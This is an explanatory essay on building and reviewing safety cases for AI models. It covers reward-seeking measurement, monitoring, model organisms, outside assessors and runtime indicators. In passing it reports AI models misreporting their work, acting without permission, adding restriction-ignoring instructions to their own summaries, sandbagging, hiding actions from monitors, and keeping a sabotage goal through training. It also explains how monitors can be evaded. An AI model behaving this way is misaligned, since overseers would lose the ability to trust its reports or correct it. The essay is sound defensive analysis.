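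A bad test result is easier to interpret than a good one. In OpenAI's experiment, awareness of being tested tended to improve behaviour, so a model that misbehaves in a test may well behave worse outside it. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI didn't need to know the model's motives to see that these results defeated the claim that it was fit for release.

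### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

Researchers can change what a model believes and see whether its behaviour changes, instead of trying to hide a test from it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) do this with beliefs about the grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog. A grader is whatever scores the model's work in training or testing, or monitors it in use. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

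In one example, a version of a model from late in training was asked for a random odd number. A block of data that seemed to be included by accident suggested that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Statements in a prompt are an unreliable way to change a model's beliefs, because the model may distrust them. Højmark and colleagues instead continue the model's training on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all written as if some fact were true. They make two copies of the model and teach them opposite facts. One copy learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learns the reverse. Both then write code, and the researchers calculate

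grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both preferences and negative for one that followed the leadership's. The grader's and leadership's preferences must conflict, because a model that learned only that graders like comprehensions might use them because it assumed that users like them too.

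The researchers applied this method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The grader gap generally grew over the run. The gap stayed small when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

They then used the same method on honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, and the other that it rewards honesty. The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did. A good score on an honesty test may therefore show only that the model believed the grader was rewarding honesty.

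#### Does the measurement work?

Nobody knows the true motives of o3, so Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models to cheat for higher scores. One, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had an average gap of 86 points for comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The other changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had taken up cheating less strongly. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, each to please a different authority (the user, the grader or the leadership), and the method identified the right one each time on short programming tasks.

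This is good backing evidence for comparing models, but it is less useful for setting a pass mark, because even the unmodified model had a gap of 33 points. A gap of zero wouldn't prove alignment either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other motives that training might produce, such as wanting to be deployed. A model with that motive might side with the leadership, who decide on deployment, and so look obedient in this test.

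The method also requires the model to believe the invented documents. A commenter on the version posted on the LessWrong forum, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, asks whether the method works only because models haven't yet learned to distrust their training data. It may stop working if developers start training models against this measurement.

### Training records

An author can also argue that a model has no reason to misbehave because its training never rewarded misbehaviour. Developers have direct evidence of what they rewarded, since they can inspect the tasks, the model's answers and the scores. But this is much weaker evidence of what the model learned.

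Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing program that earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. An inspector would have found nothing wrong with the rewards, because the program received them only when it did what its designers wanted. Similarly, a coding agent that never earned a reward for deception could still have learned to satisfy whoever is checking.

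Training records are therefore more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. If they show that the grader often rewarded the coding agent for hiding failed tests, the company has a specific reason to expect the agent to hide failures at work. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity for awareness of the grader during training and detected it in about 5% of the sampled episodes. This shows that such awareness wasn't extremely rare, but not how often it changed the model's behavior.

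Astera's *Модель OpenAI сама добавляла инструкции об отказе от ограничений*, a Russian news report, describes 27 cases in which an OpenAI research model added unrelated instructions to its own working summaries. These included suggestions to ignore its usual restrictions and, in one case, an instruction not to obey companies or governments. The model didn't follow that instruction when it continued the task. OpenAI said such cases were rare, and that the examples it disclosed came from different models and conditions, so they can't be used to calculate an overall rate. They show that the behaviour can occur, but a safety case would also need to state how many summaries OpenAI had checked.

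Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If a grader can see the reasoning and penalises suspicious passages, the model may learn to leave them out. OpenAI's guidelines therefore keep the reasoning hidden from automated graders. Without such a rule, the absence of suspicious passages might be a result of the grading, and monitors that read the reasoning would be much less useful.

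### Evidence from inside the model

If researchers could read a model's motives from its internal activity, they would depend less on what it does or writes. In 2024 Anthropic published three hypothetical sketches of how a safety case might address sabotage by a future model. One is based on reading the model's internal activity, another on controlling the model, and the third on analysing the incentives its training created. Anthropic assumes the model can recognise tests and defeat monitoring, so developers can't argue that it is incapable of sabotage. The table shows the claims developers would have to support and the evidence offered in the first sketch.

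| Threat | Claim the developer has to support | Evidence in the first sketch |
|---|---|---|
| The model sabotages the developer's work through many separate actions | The developer can prevent this well enough to keep the risk very low | Monitors detect internal signs of deception or harmful plans |
| The model hides abilities or motives until deployment | It can't show significantly different abilities or motives in tests and in use | Changing its belief about whether it is in a test doesn't change its behaviour |
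| The model undermines the checks in which it takes part | It won't undermine those checks | The same monitors detect the attempt |

Developers look for "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to ideas such as deception. They identify the features that matter, then watch for them whenever the model is running. They also use features to make the model believe that it is either being tested or in unmonitored use. If it performs a dangerous task no better when it believes it is unmonitored, that is evidence that it is not deliberately underperforming in tests.

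This part of the sketch tests the same problem as the work on graders, but by changing the model's internal activity instead of training it on invented documents. The test works only if this changes what the model believes. Otherwise, the model's behaviour would stay the same even if it was scheming.

The monitoring works only if the model cannot carry out a harmful plan without activating the features the developer is watching. This condition may not hold if the developer has missed a feature or the model represents deception in an unexpected way. Anthropic also requires developers never to use the features in training, because the model might learn to avoid activating them. A safety case would therefore need records of the training as well as the monitor's results.

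Anthropic describes its evidence as hypothetical and based on optimistic assumptions about experimental results. It thinks none of the three sketches fully addresses the risk of sabotage. The sketches are useful as a list of claims that developers would have to support, but they don't show that anyone can support them.

### Models trained to misbehave

In the first sketch, the developer tests its monitors on three "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. In the imagined result, at least one suspicious feature activates every time one of these models misbehaves, and none activates in situations the developer believes are harmless. Switching off the features also stops the misbehaviour, which suggests that they help cause it.

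This is evidence about the monitor, so it is backing evidence for a clean result on the real model. It also involves a substitution, because the developer has to assume that harmful motives that arise by accident look like those researchers put there. Three successes out of three are weak evidence about a fourth kind of misbehaviour. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for development methods would put the chance of success next time at 4 in 5, but only if the next kind is comparable to the first three.

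OpenAI and Apollo also used a model organism, but to test whether safety training removes a hidden goal. The Decoder reports that they gave a model the goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5", then put it through alignment training. The sabotage stopped, but it returned when testers used prompts designed to bring it out. The experiment gives an example of a model that had a bad motive but passed ordinary tests.

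The company could use the same approach before relying on tests of its coding agent. It could train one copy to leak passwords when it believes that nobody is watching, then ask testers to identify that copy without telling them which one it is. A clean report from these testers on the real agent would be weak evidence if they missed the altered copy, and stronger evidence if they found it.

### Logs of real use

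Using checked logs of real use avoids some of these substitutions. But to treat the logs as evidence of alignment, the author has to assume that the model had opportunities to misbehave and didn't take them.

Suppose an agent would do serious damage only if it had both a high-value target and a gap in the monitoring, and that it has both in one task per million. In 300,000 tasks, the expected number of such opportunities is 0.3, so even an agent that would take every opportunity has a 74% chance of encountering none and keeping a perfect record. The company should count opportunities as well as tasks, although it can't count those that depend on monitoring gaps nobody knows about.

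Real use can still reveal misconduct that tests miss, as it did with OpenAI's long-running model. Logs of such misconduct are stronger evidence against the claim that a model is aligned than tests that found no misconduct are for it.

### A safety case before the model exists

A developer may have to make claims about a model's alignment before training it, because a model can cause harm during training. OpenAI's September guidelines ask developers to write a safety case before they train a frontier model with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the safety case, and any one of them should be able to stop the run. The managers in charge of the run should also be accountable for the case and for the response to any incident.

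At this stage, all evidence about the finished model's behaviour is indirect, because the finished model doesn't exist yet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller ones, partly to gather more evidence of alignment. Using that evidence requires the side-claim that the larger run won't produce misconduct that the smaller ones didn't. Højmark and colleagues found that o3's grader gap grew during training, which is a reason to check the side-claim again as the larger run proceeds.

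Evidence about containment, the restrictions on what a model can reach, can be more direct than evidence about whether the model will act against its developers' intentions. The restricted environment exists before training starts, so testers can try to break out of it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a system that partly reflects this difference, in which developers have to pass a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

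| Stage | Where people use the model | What its safety depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments without live internet access | Mainly containment and monitoring, because alignment is less certain |
| Internal deployment | Practical work by OpenAI's employees | More on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system |
| External deployment | Work by outside people and organisations | Also more on alignment and surrounding controls |

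Before OpenAI relies more on alignment, it has seen how the model behaved at the previous stage. But good behavior with less access and fewer opportunities is only indirect evidence of how the model will behave when it has more of both.

Containment can fail too. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training got limited internet access in September through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI now uses several layers of protection so that it doesn't rely on any single one. As with the two-legged arguments, the layers add less protection if one hidden fault can defeat several at once.

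### The four claims Apollo will assess

In November 2026, Apollo agreed to assess four narrower claims about OpenAI's models. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the claims and the evidence OpenAI will provide for the first stage, including training data, saved model versions and flagged behaviour. "Subversion" here means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. The table lists evidence that could bear on each claim.

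| Claim | Direct evidence | Indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion | The tasks, answers and rewards from the training run itself, with checks for subversion that earned a reward | Changes in the grader gap between saved versions; records of similar runs |
| Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke it do not bring out subversion | Results of such tests on the models named in the claim | Results from earlier versions; tests with weaker methods |
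| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Complete logs of that use, checked by people or programs able to recognise an attempt | The number of alerts from monitors; reports from employees; conduct in tests |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Known cases of subversion in the same model, with a count of how many its reasoning revealed | Tests in which researchers tell a model to misbehave secretly; results from model organisms |

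The second claim also needs backing evidence that the tests are "strong". Otherwise, the claim could rest on tests so easy that no model would fail them. Apollo could assess the tests' strength by measuring how often they expose models that researchers have trained to subvert their developers.

The first three claims are about what has already happened, so records can support them directly. Even if all three are true, the model may still be scheming. Like the program that ran to the right, it could have learned the wrong goal from correct rewards. It could also have recognised the tests and behaved well in them, and had no good opportunity to act against its developers' intentions during internal use.

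The fourth claim matters most because the second and third depend on it. If the model can hide subversive reasoning and its actions look like ordinary mistakes, testers and log checkers may both miss an attempt. It is also the hardest to support directly. Researchers can't calculate how often the model's reasoning reveals subversion without knowing about the attempts it didn't reveal. They can create known cases by telling a model to misbehave, but a model that follows an instruction may reason differently from one that is scheming.

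The existing evidence on this claim is not encouraging. In OpenAI's sandbagging experiment, the monitor that read Astra's reasoning missed most of its deliberate failures. Apollo would need to explain why this result doesn't apply, show that other monitors catch more, or limit the claim to the kinds of subversion that monitors can detect.

Establishing all four claims would still provide much better evidence than clean test results alone. A motive that training did not reward would have to arise by accident, stay hidden under strong tests, lead to no attempts in months of use and leave no trace in the model's reasoning. The evidence is less convincing if one cause, such as a general ability to recognise when it is being observed, could explain several of these results. Limits on what Apollo can see and publish also restrict how far outsiders can check its conclusions.

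### Are these still safety cases?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan doubt that arguments of this kind should be called "safety cases". They object to judging safety only at the point of release, and they argue that the field relies on the reputation of safety engineering without using enough of its methods. Early papers justified safety cases for frontier AI partly on the grounds that nuclear power and aviation use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this history is relevant only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods.

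One such method begins with hazards. Engineers identify what could go wrong, assess how likely and serious it is, choose ways to reduce the risk, and keep checking throughout the system's life. The safety case records that work. For deception, developers would have to ask before training whether a planned method might encourage it, instead of waiting to test the finished model. Feakins and colleagues also want managers to consider the risk of new designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read.

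They also object to dividing the argument into separate cases, such as one for initial training, because a model's behaviour depends on decisions at several stages and each case may leave out how those decisions interact. They criticise the suggestion that arguments about a company's training and culture matter only for less capable systems. They think a more capable and less transparent model is more likely to need a well-run organisation around it.

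Feakins and colleagues consider the objection that advanced AI is too new for older methods, and answer that many of those methods don't depend on a particular technology. This answer is convincing for identifying hazards, recording decisions and assigning responsibility, since a company can do all three without understanding how a model works inside. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines partly address the critique, because they require a safety case before training and make named managers responsible for it.

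The best reply is that the older methods can prove less about AI models than about aircraft. Aircraft engineers can often predict from physics how a design decision will affect safety, but developers have no comparable theory of how a training method affects a model's motives. They have to test whether their precautions worked, and a scheming model, unlike an aircraft wing, may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI makes part of this argument in its guidelines, where it calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that unexpected behaviour at each new level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

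This reply explains why alignment cases rely heavily on tests, but it also supports one of the critics' main points. If developers can't connect their precautions to the model's behaviour as reliably as aircraft engineers can, the success of safety cases in aviation is weak evidence that they will work for AI. Developers can still adopt the parts of aviation safety cases that transfer. For the coding agent, the company could record why each training method might encourage deception, what it did to prevent this and which tests could reveal a failure. It would also have to repeat the analysis when the agent gained new access.

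## How reviewers check that the evidence supports the conclusion

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go into service, so someone else has to check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the developer reviews its own case and a certifying authority then looks for serious flaws in the reasoning or the evidence. The standard for Goal Structuring Notation uses a procedure that Kelly proposed in 2007:

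1. Find the claims, the evidence and the links between them.
2. Check the structure for errors, such as a claim with nothing beneath it.
3. Check that the wording tells a reader enough to follow the argument.
4. Criticise the argument and look for ways to defeat it.

Reviewers can run out of time before they start criticizing the argument. According to Yu and colleagues, a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to search that much material for the argument may end up commenting mainly on the presentation. They also know less about the system than its developers, who may forget to explain what they take for granted.

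### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe and ignited, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had recently drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

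The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the inquiry in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, so lack of time doesn't explain the failure. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But even if the fleet had gone 30 years without a fire of this kind, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the rate of such fires at one every ten years. The reassuring record couldn't replace a search for ways the aircraft might catch fire.

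Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to show that an aircraft is safe will collect reasons to think so. A reviewer who reads only those reasons may also come to believe the aircraft is safe.

One reply is that the Nimrod team did the work badly. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* includes another extract from the inquiry, in which Haddon-Cave concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. This defends the method, but it doesn't explain how to make people careful when they already believe the aircraft is safe.

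Other defenders accept more of the criticism. Hawkins lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice, along with writing the case after the design is finished and treating it as paperwork. He wants authors to look for ways the system may be unsafe. BlackBerry QNX, which makes software for safety-critical equipment, goes further. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the company asked its engineers to argue that the system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias helps them find faults. Both replies answer Leveson by changing the author's task from defending the system to attacking it. This change is sensible, but a company's account of its own practice is weak evidence of how well it works.

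### Eliminative argumentation

BlackBerry QNX took its approach from *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein. They argue that a claim deserves confidence only to the extent that someone has eliminated the reasons for doubting it, so a successful test supports the claim only if it removes a particular doubt.

Reviewers can divide the reasons for doubting an argument, called defeaters, into three kinds. A simple example of an argument open to doubt is that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. Another example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous, which rests partly on a design review that found no ambiguities.

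| Defeater | What it attacks | Tweety | Keypad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin | Experts find an ambiguous marking |
| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is a bat | The experts reviewed an old version of the design |
| Undercutting | The inference | Tweety belongs to a species that flies, but is too young | The experts' review process was poor |

To use the method, the author or reviewer looks for counterexamples to each claim, faults in each piece of evidence, and circumstances in which each inference would fail. They make vague doubts more specific, then either remove each one with evidence or argument or record that it remains. Goodenough and colleagues admit that people can keep raising doubts forever, so they stop pursuing a doubt when its answer is obvious enough that nobody could credibly question it.

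The keypad's designers also have logs that show no user errors. Together, the review and the logs leave six specific doubts. The designers can remove four, but they can't yet show that the people in the trials were typical users or that they used the device in typical conditions. Goodenough and colleagues write the result as 4|6, read as "four out of six", which counts the doubts removed and is not a probability that the claim is true.

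#### Doubts about the coding agent's record

The coding agent's company could apply the method to its claim that the new release leaks a secret in fewer than 4 tasks per million. This claim rests on the previous release's record of one leak in two million tasks, which gives a 95% upper limit of 2.4 leaks per million.

Suppose the company has also run its 5,000 tests with decoy passwords on each release. The old release leaked a decoy in 50 tests and the new one in 45. Allowing for chance, the new release could leak up to 1.26 times as often as the old one, again as a 95% limit. Multiplying the two limits gives 3.0 leaks per million, which is below 4. The company then lists its doubts.

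| Doubt | Kind | What the company does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new release has already leaked a secret in its 30,000 trial tasks | Rebutting | Searches the logs for every secret, including encoded copies, and finds none | Removed |
| The old logs missed some routes by which a secret could leave | Undermining | Finds that nobody logged error reports during the first 500,000 tasks, and drops those tasks | Removed |
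| The checkers missed decoys that the agent had encoded | Undermining | Decodes the outgoing data and counts again | Removed |
| Too few decoys leaked to compare the releases | Undercutting | Calculates the limit of 1.26 | Removed |
| The new release is better at recognising decoys | Undercutting | Nothing yet | Remains |
| The new release leaks more in long tasks, and the decoy tasks were short | Undercutting | Nothing yet | Remains |
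| Future tasks will expose the agent to more secrets | Undercutting | Can't check this before release | Remains |

Dropping the unlogged tasks leaves one leak in 1.5 million, which raises the old release's upper limit to 3.2 per million. Multiplying that by 1.26 gives 3.99, so the claim still holds, but with almost no margin and three remaining doubts. The company could relax the limit on leaks to 5 per million, because its limits for destroyed data, leaks and disabled safeguards add up to 9 serious actions per million and the overall limit is 10. It could also run decoy tests that last several hours, since the developer trained this release to persist.

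The company has removed four of the seven doubts, written as 4|7. If it combined the remaining three into one general doubt that tests differ from real use, the count would become 4|5 without anyone having learned anything. Graydon and Holloway found much the same flaw in a numerical method whose score changed when they merged hazards. Goodenough and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by paying little attention to the total and focusing on which doubts remain and whether removing them is worth the effort.

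### A separate argument for confidence

All seven doubts concern one link, and a full case may have hundreds of links, so the author needs a place outside the main argument to answer them. Hawkins's advice to keep risk and confidence apart comes from *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, a 2011 paper by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues. In their proposal, the main safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards, and a confidence argument attached to each link gives the reasons to believe that the link holds. The table shows the kinds of link, with examples from the coding agent.

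| Link | What the author asserts | What the confidence argument has to show |
|---|---|---|
| From claims to a higher claim | Limits on destroyed data, leaks and disabled safeguards are enough to limit all serious actions | The list of serious actions is complete |
| From a claim to its context | The company's list of safeguards is the right one to use | The list fits the live network, and whoever compiled it was careful |
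| From evidence to a claim | The old logs show one leak in two million tasks | The logs are complete and belong to the right release |

In each confidence argument, the author has to give grounds for believing the assertion, identify the gaps in what they know, and explain why those gaps are too small to matter. Hawkins and colleagues call these gaps "assurance deficits". Identifying them helps reviewers because evidence against the claim may lie where nobody has looked. If an author claims that a program always returns a value, but nobody has analysed it for infinite loops, the reviewer should ask how likely such an analysis would be to find one.

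Separating the safety argument from the confidence argument could make a case based on indirect evidence worse if the author put the wrong claims in the confidence argument. The claim that the new release leaks secrets no more often than the old one is about the system, so under Hawkins and colleagues' rule it belongs in the safety argument. Whether the checkers counted the decoys correctly belongs in the confidence argument. An author who put both in the confidence argument would be moving the claim about leaks, the most doubtful in the case, out of the main argument.

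### Checklists of fallacies

Reviewers can also check for common errors of reasoning. Greenwell, Holloway and Knight, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, studied three industrial safety cases. They found a significant number of fallacies, many of them of similar kinds, and compiled a classified list for authors and regulators to use. Common faults in safety arguments include giving the wrong reasons for a claim, drawing the wrong conclusion and leaving out key evidence. For the coding agent, a reviewer might ask:

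- **Does the argument assume its own conclusion?** The monitor has missed no incidents, according to a list of incidents that the monitor produced.
- **Does a word change its meaning?** The test report says that the company "reviews" every action, meaning that a program records it. The safety case then treats this as proof that a person reads it.
- **Does the argument go from the parts to the whole?** The model, the permissions and the monitor each passed their tests, so the author concludes that they are safe together.
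- **Has the author left out unfavourable evidence?** The trial results exclude a week in which the agent deleted a test database, because engineers were changing the network at the time.

A checklist like this takes little effort and doesn't require much knowledge of the system, but it covers only the reasoning. If a list of hazards leaves out the one that later causes an accident, a reviewer could check every inference from the list and find nothing wrong. A bad argument can also have a true conclusion, so finding a fallacy shows that the claim lacks support but doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

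### Indefeasibility

Under Assurance 2.0, a case has dealt with enough doubts only when its argument is indefeasible, meaning that its authors can't imagine any new information that would make them change their decision.

Rushby takes this standard from the philosophy of knowledge and explains it with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes it is two. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly 12 hours earlier. She has a reason for her belief, but she would abandon that reason if she learned that the clock had stopped. Similarly, a company with a broken monitor could be right only by luck that its agent is safe.

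Evidence from tests is never complete, but Rushby argues that it can still meet the standard. He distinguishes two kinds of weakness. One is a matter of degree, as when testers have tried only some of the possible inputs. Authors can manage this by running more tests or adding an analysis that covers every input. The other makes the evidence worthless, as when testers ran the wrong version or had no reliable way to recognise a failure. Rushby calls this "noetic" defeat, and authors have to rule it out.

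For the coding agent, having only a few leaked decoys would weaken the evidence but not invalidate it. If the new release recognises decoys and the old one didn't, however, the comparison between them could be worthless no matter how many decoys the company uses. The company should therefore investigate that possibility before paying for more decoy tests of the same kind.

Rushby also considers whether the standard would encourage endless objections from reviewers and bloated cases from authors trying to anticipate them. He expects the opposite from a well-prepared case, because its authors can quickly dismiss a poor objection with reasons they have already recorded. An objection can itself be wrong. In an example he borrows from philosophy, we see Tom Grabit steal a library book, but his mother says he is away and has an identical twin. Her claim would be a good reason to doubt what we saw,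 but she has dementia and there is no twin.

Under Assurance 2.0, authors don't have to remove every doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system designed to tolerate two faults, on good evidence that no mission will produce more. A third fault is still possible, and the evaluators can estimate its likelihood and consequences, then accept or reject the risk, provided they decide deliberately and record the decision. They finish with a "sentencing statement", which explains how they understand the system, what they think of the case and whether to deploy the system. Bloomfield and Rushby also want tools to keep answered doubts on record, so that later reviewers can see how the authors dealt with them.

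The standard is weak in one respect: it depends on what people can imagine. A team that thinks an aircraft is "safe anyway" will imagine few ways for it to fail, and may sincerely believe that its case is indefeasible. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a related limit when they discuss the two Boeing 737 Max crashes. In their view, Boeing ignored established safety requirements and the American regulator's oversight was weak. They also hold that no method of assurance can work without a genuine safety culture.

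### How many faults do reviewers find?

Goodenough and colleagues explain their method with examples, but they don't measure whether reviewers who use it find more faults. Researchers could test this by planting 20 known faults in a safety case and giving it to two groups of reviewers, only one of which has been taught the method. Without such a test, a review that finds no faults is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how often reviewers miss a serious one.

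A company can roughly estimate how many faults its reviewers have missed by having two people review the same safety case separately. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 8 faults appear on both lists. The second reviewer has found 8 of the first reviewer's 12 faults, or two-thirds. If that reviewer also found two-thirds of all the faults, there are about 15 in total. The two have found 14 between them, so about one remains. This assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. If both overlook the same difficult faults, the estimate will be too low.

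Expert reviewers are also expensive, as Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues noted in an early paper on automating reviews, *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2016). Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could review safety cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, used the rules to write prompts, and gave cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing to four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They scored the resulting reviews on coherence, usefulness and informativeness.

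DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. Most of the models produced fairly good reviews, but they sometimes made things up or gave comments too general to help the author. Yu and colleagues conclude that language models can assist human reviewers but not replace them. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The three scores are also proxies, since a review can be coherent and informative about ten small problems and still miss the one that makes the system dangerous. Planting faults in a safety case and checking whether the models find them would be a more direct test.

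A language model that reviews another model's safety case may make the same mistakes as that model. If a model reviews its own safety case, the developer also needs evidence that it won't conceal problems with itself.

### Outside reviewers at OpenAI

The Nimrod's safety case failed even though it had an independent adviser, so independence isn't enough. Outside reviewers also need access to the evidence and the freedom to report what they find. Two arrangements at OpenAI in 2026 show how much the terms of outside review can vary.

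From 21 July to 11 August, Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

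METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with the user's full permissions. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected safeguards in live use, but they had not verified this.

Goodenough and colleagues would call the hidden actions an undermining defeater for any claim that rests on the old logs. Suppose a safety case cited the absence of misconduct in the monitors' records as evidence that OpenAI's models had behaved well in internal use. Fixing the vulnerability would make later logs more reliable, but it wouldn't restore confidence in the earlier ones. To do that, OpenAI would have to show from other records that no agent had exploited the vulnerability. And if two visitors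 could find several vulnerabilities in three weeks, it is reasonable to expect more.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. This makes a favourable summary less informative. Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewers would find a serious flaw 80% of the time if one existed, and would always report favourably on a sound system. A favourable report is then five times as likely for a sound system as for a flawed one. If the company could silently remove half of the bad findings, a flawed system would get a favourable summary 60% of the time, and a sound system would be only about 1.7 times as likely to get one. Nothing suggests that OpenAI removed findings to make the summary more favourable, but readers of the summary can't check. METR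 and Redwood expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

#### The assessors of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The table is based on the terms that thezvi quotes and describes.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
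| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A single run, although METR had proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

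Apollo's terms are better than the summer pilot's in one important way. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for this just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, so readers will at least know where evidence is missing. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

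Critics compare these terms with a pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi argues that the agreements fall well short of that pledge. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat, OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three former OpenAI safety researchers object that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. thezvi still thinks the four assessors are good choices and their work will be useful, especially as a step towards broader access.

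The criticism about internal chat matters because reviewers may need to see what engineers were worried about to find doubts that the developer hasn't thought of or has decided not to mention. Reviewers who see only the evidence named in an agreement can still check whether it supports the claims. Transluce will at least see documents from OpenAI's safety cases, so it can compare what the tests cover with what they must cover to support the argument.

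### Keeping the case true after release

Even a thorough review applies only to the system and operating context that the reviewers saw. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* proposes a separate argument about the system in operation, connected at marked points to the argument about its design. When a fact changes, reviewers can use these connections to see which parts of the original case depend on it.

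UL 4600 requires measurements, called "safety performance indicators", while a system is in use. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it means that the associated claim is no longer true. The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, from leading ones, which give warning before harm occurs (Herd and Heinemann, 2026, *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*).

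The coding agent needs leading indicators because serious actions are so rare. At 2,000 tasks a day, the company completes about 60,000 tasks in a month. If the agent leaked secrets at the limit of 4 per million, the company would see about one leak every four months, which is too few to reveal a change quickly. The company could instead watch these:

| Claim | Monthly indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
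| The agent attempts to destroy data in fewer than 200 tasks per million | Attempts in real tasks | 19 |
| This release leaks secrets no more often than the previous one | Decoys sent out in 500 new test tasks | 10 |
| The agent's account has no permission to change a safeguard | Changes to the access rules that nobody has analysed | 1 |

An agent exactly at the limit for destructive attempts would make about 12 a month. It would reach the alarm threshold of 19 by chance, causing a false alarm, in about 4% of months. If its true rate were twice the limit, the company would get an alarm in about 87% of months. The company should decide before release what will happen after an alarm, for example that the agent loses write access until someone has reviewed the claim again. Otherwise, people who rely on the agent will be tempted to explain the alarm away.

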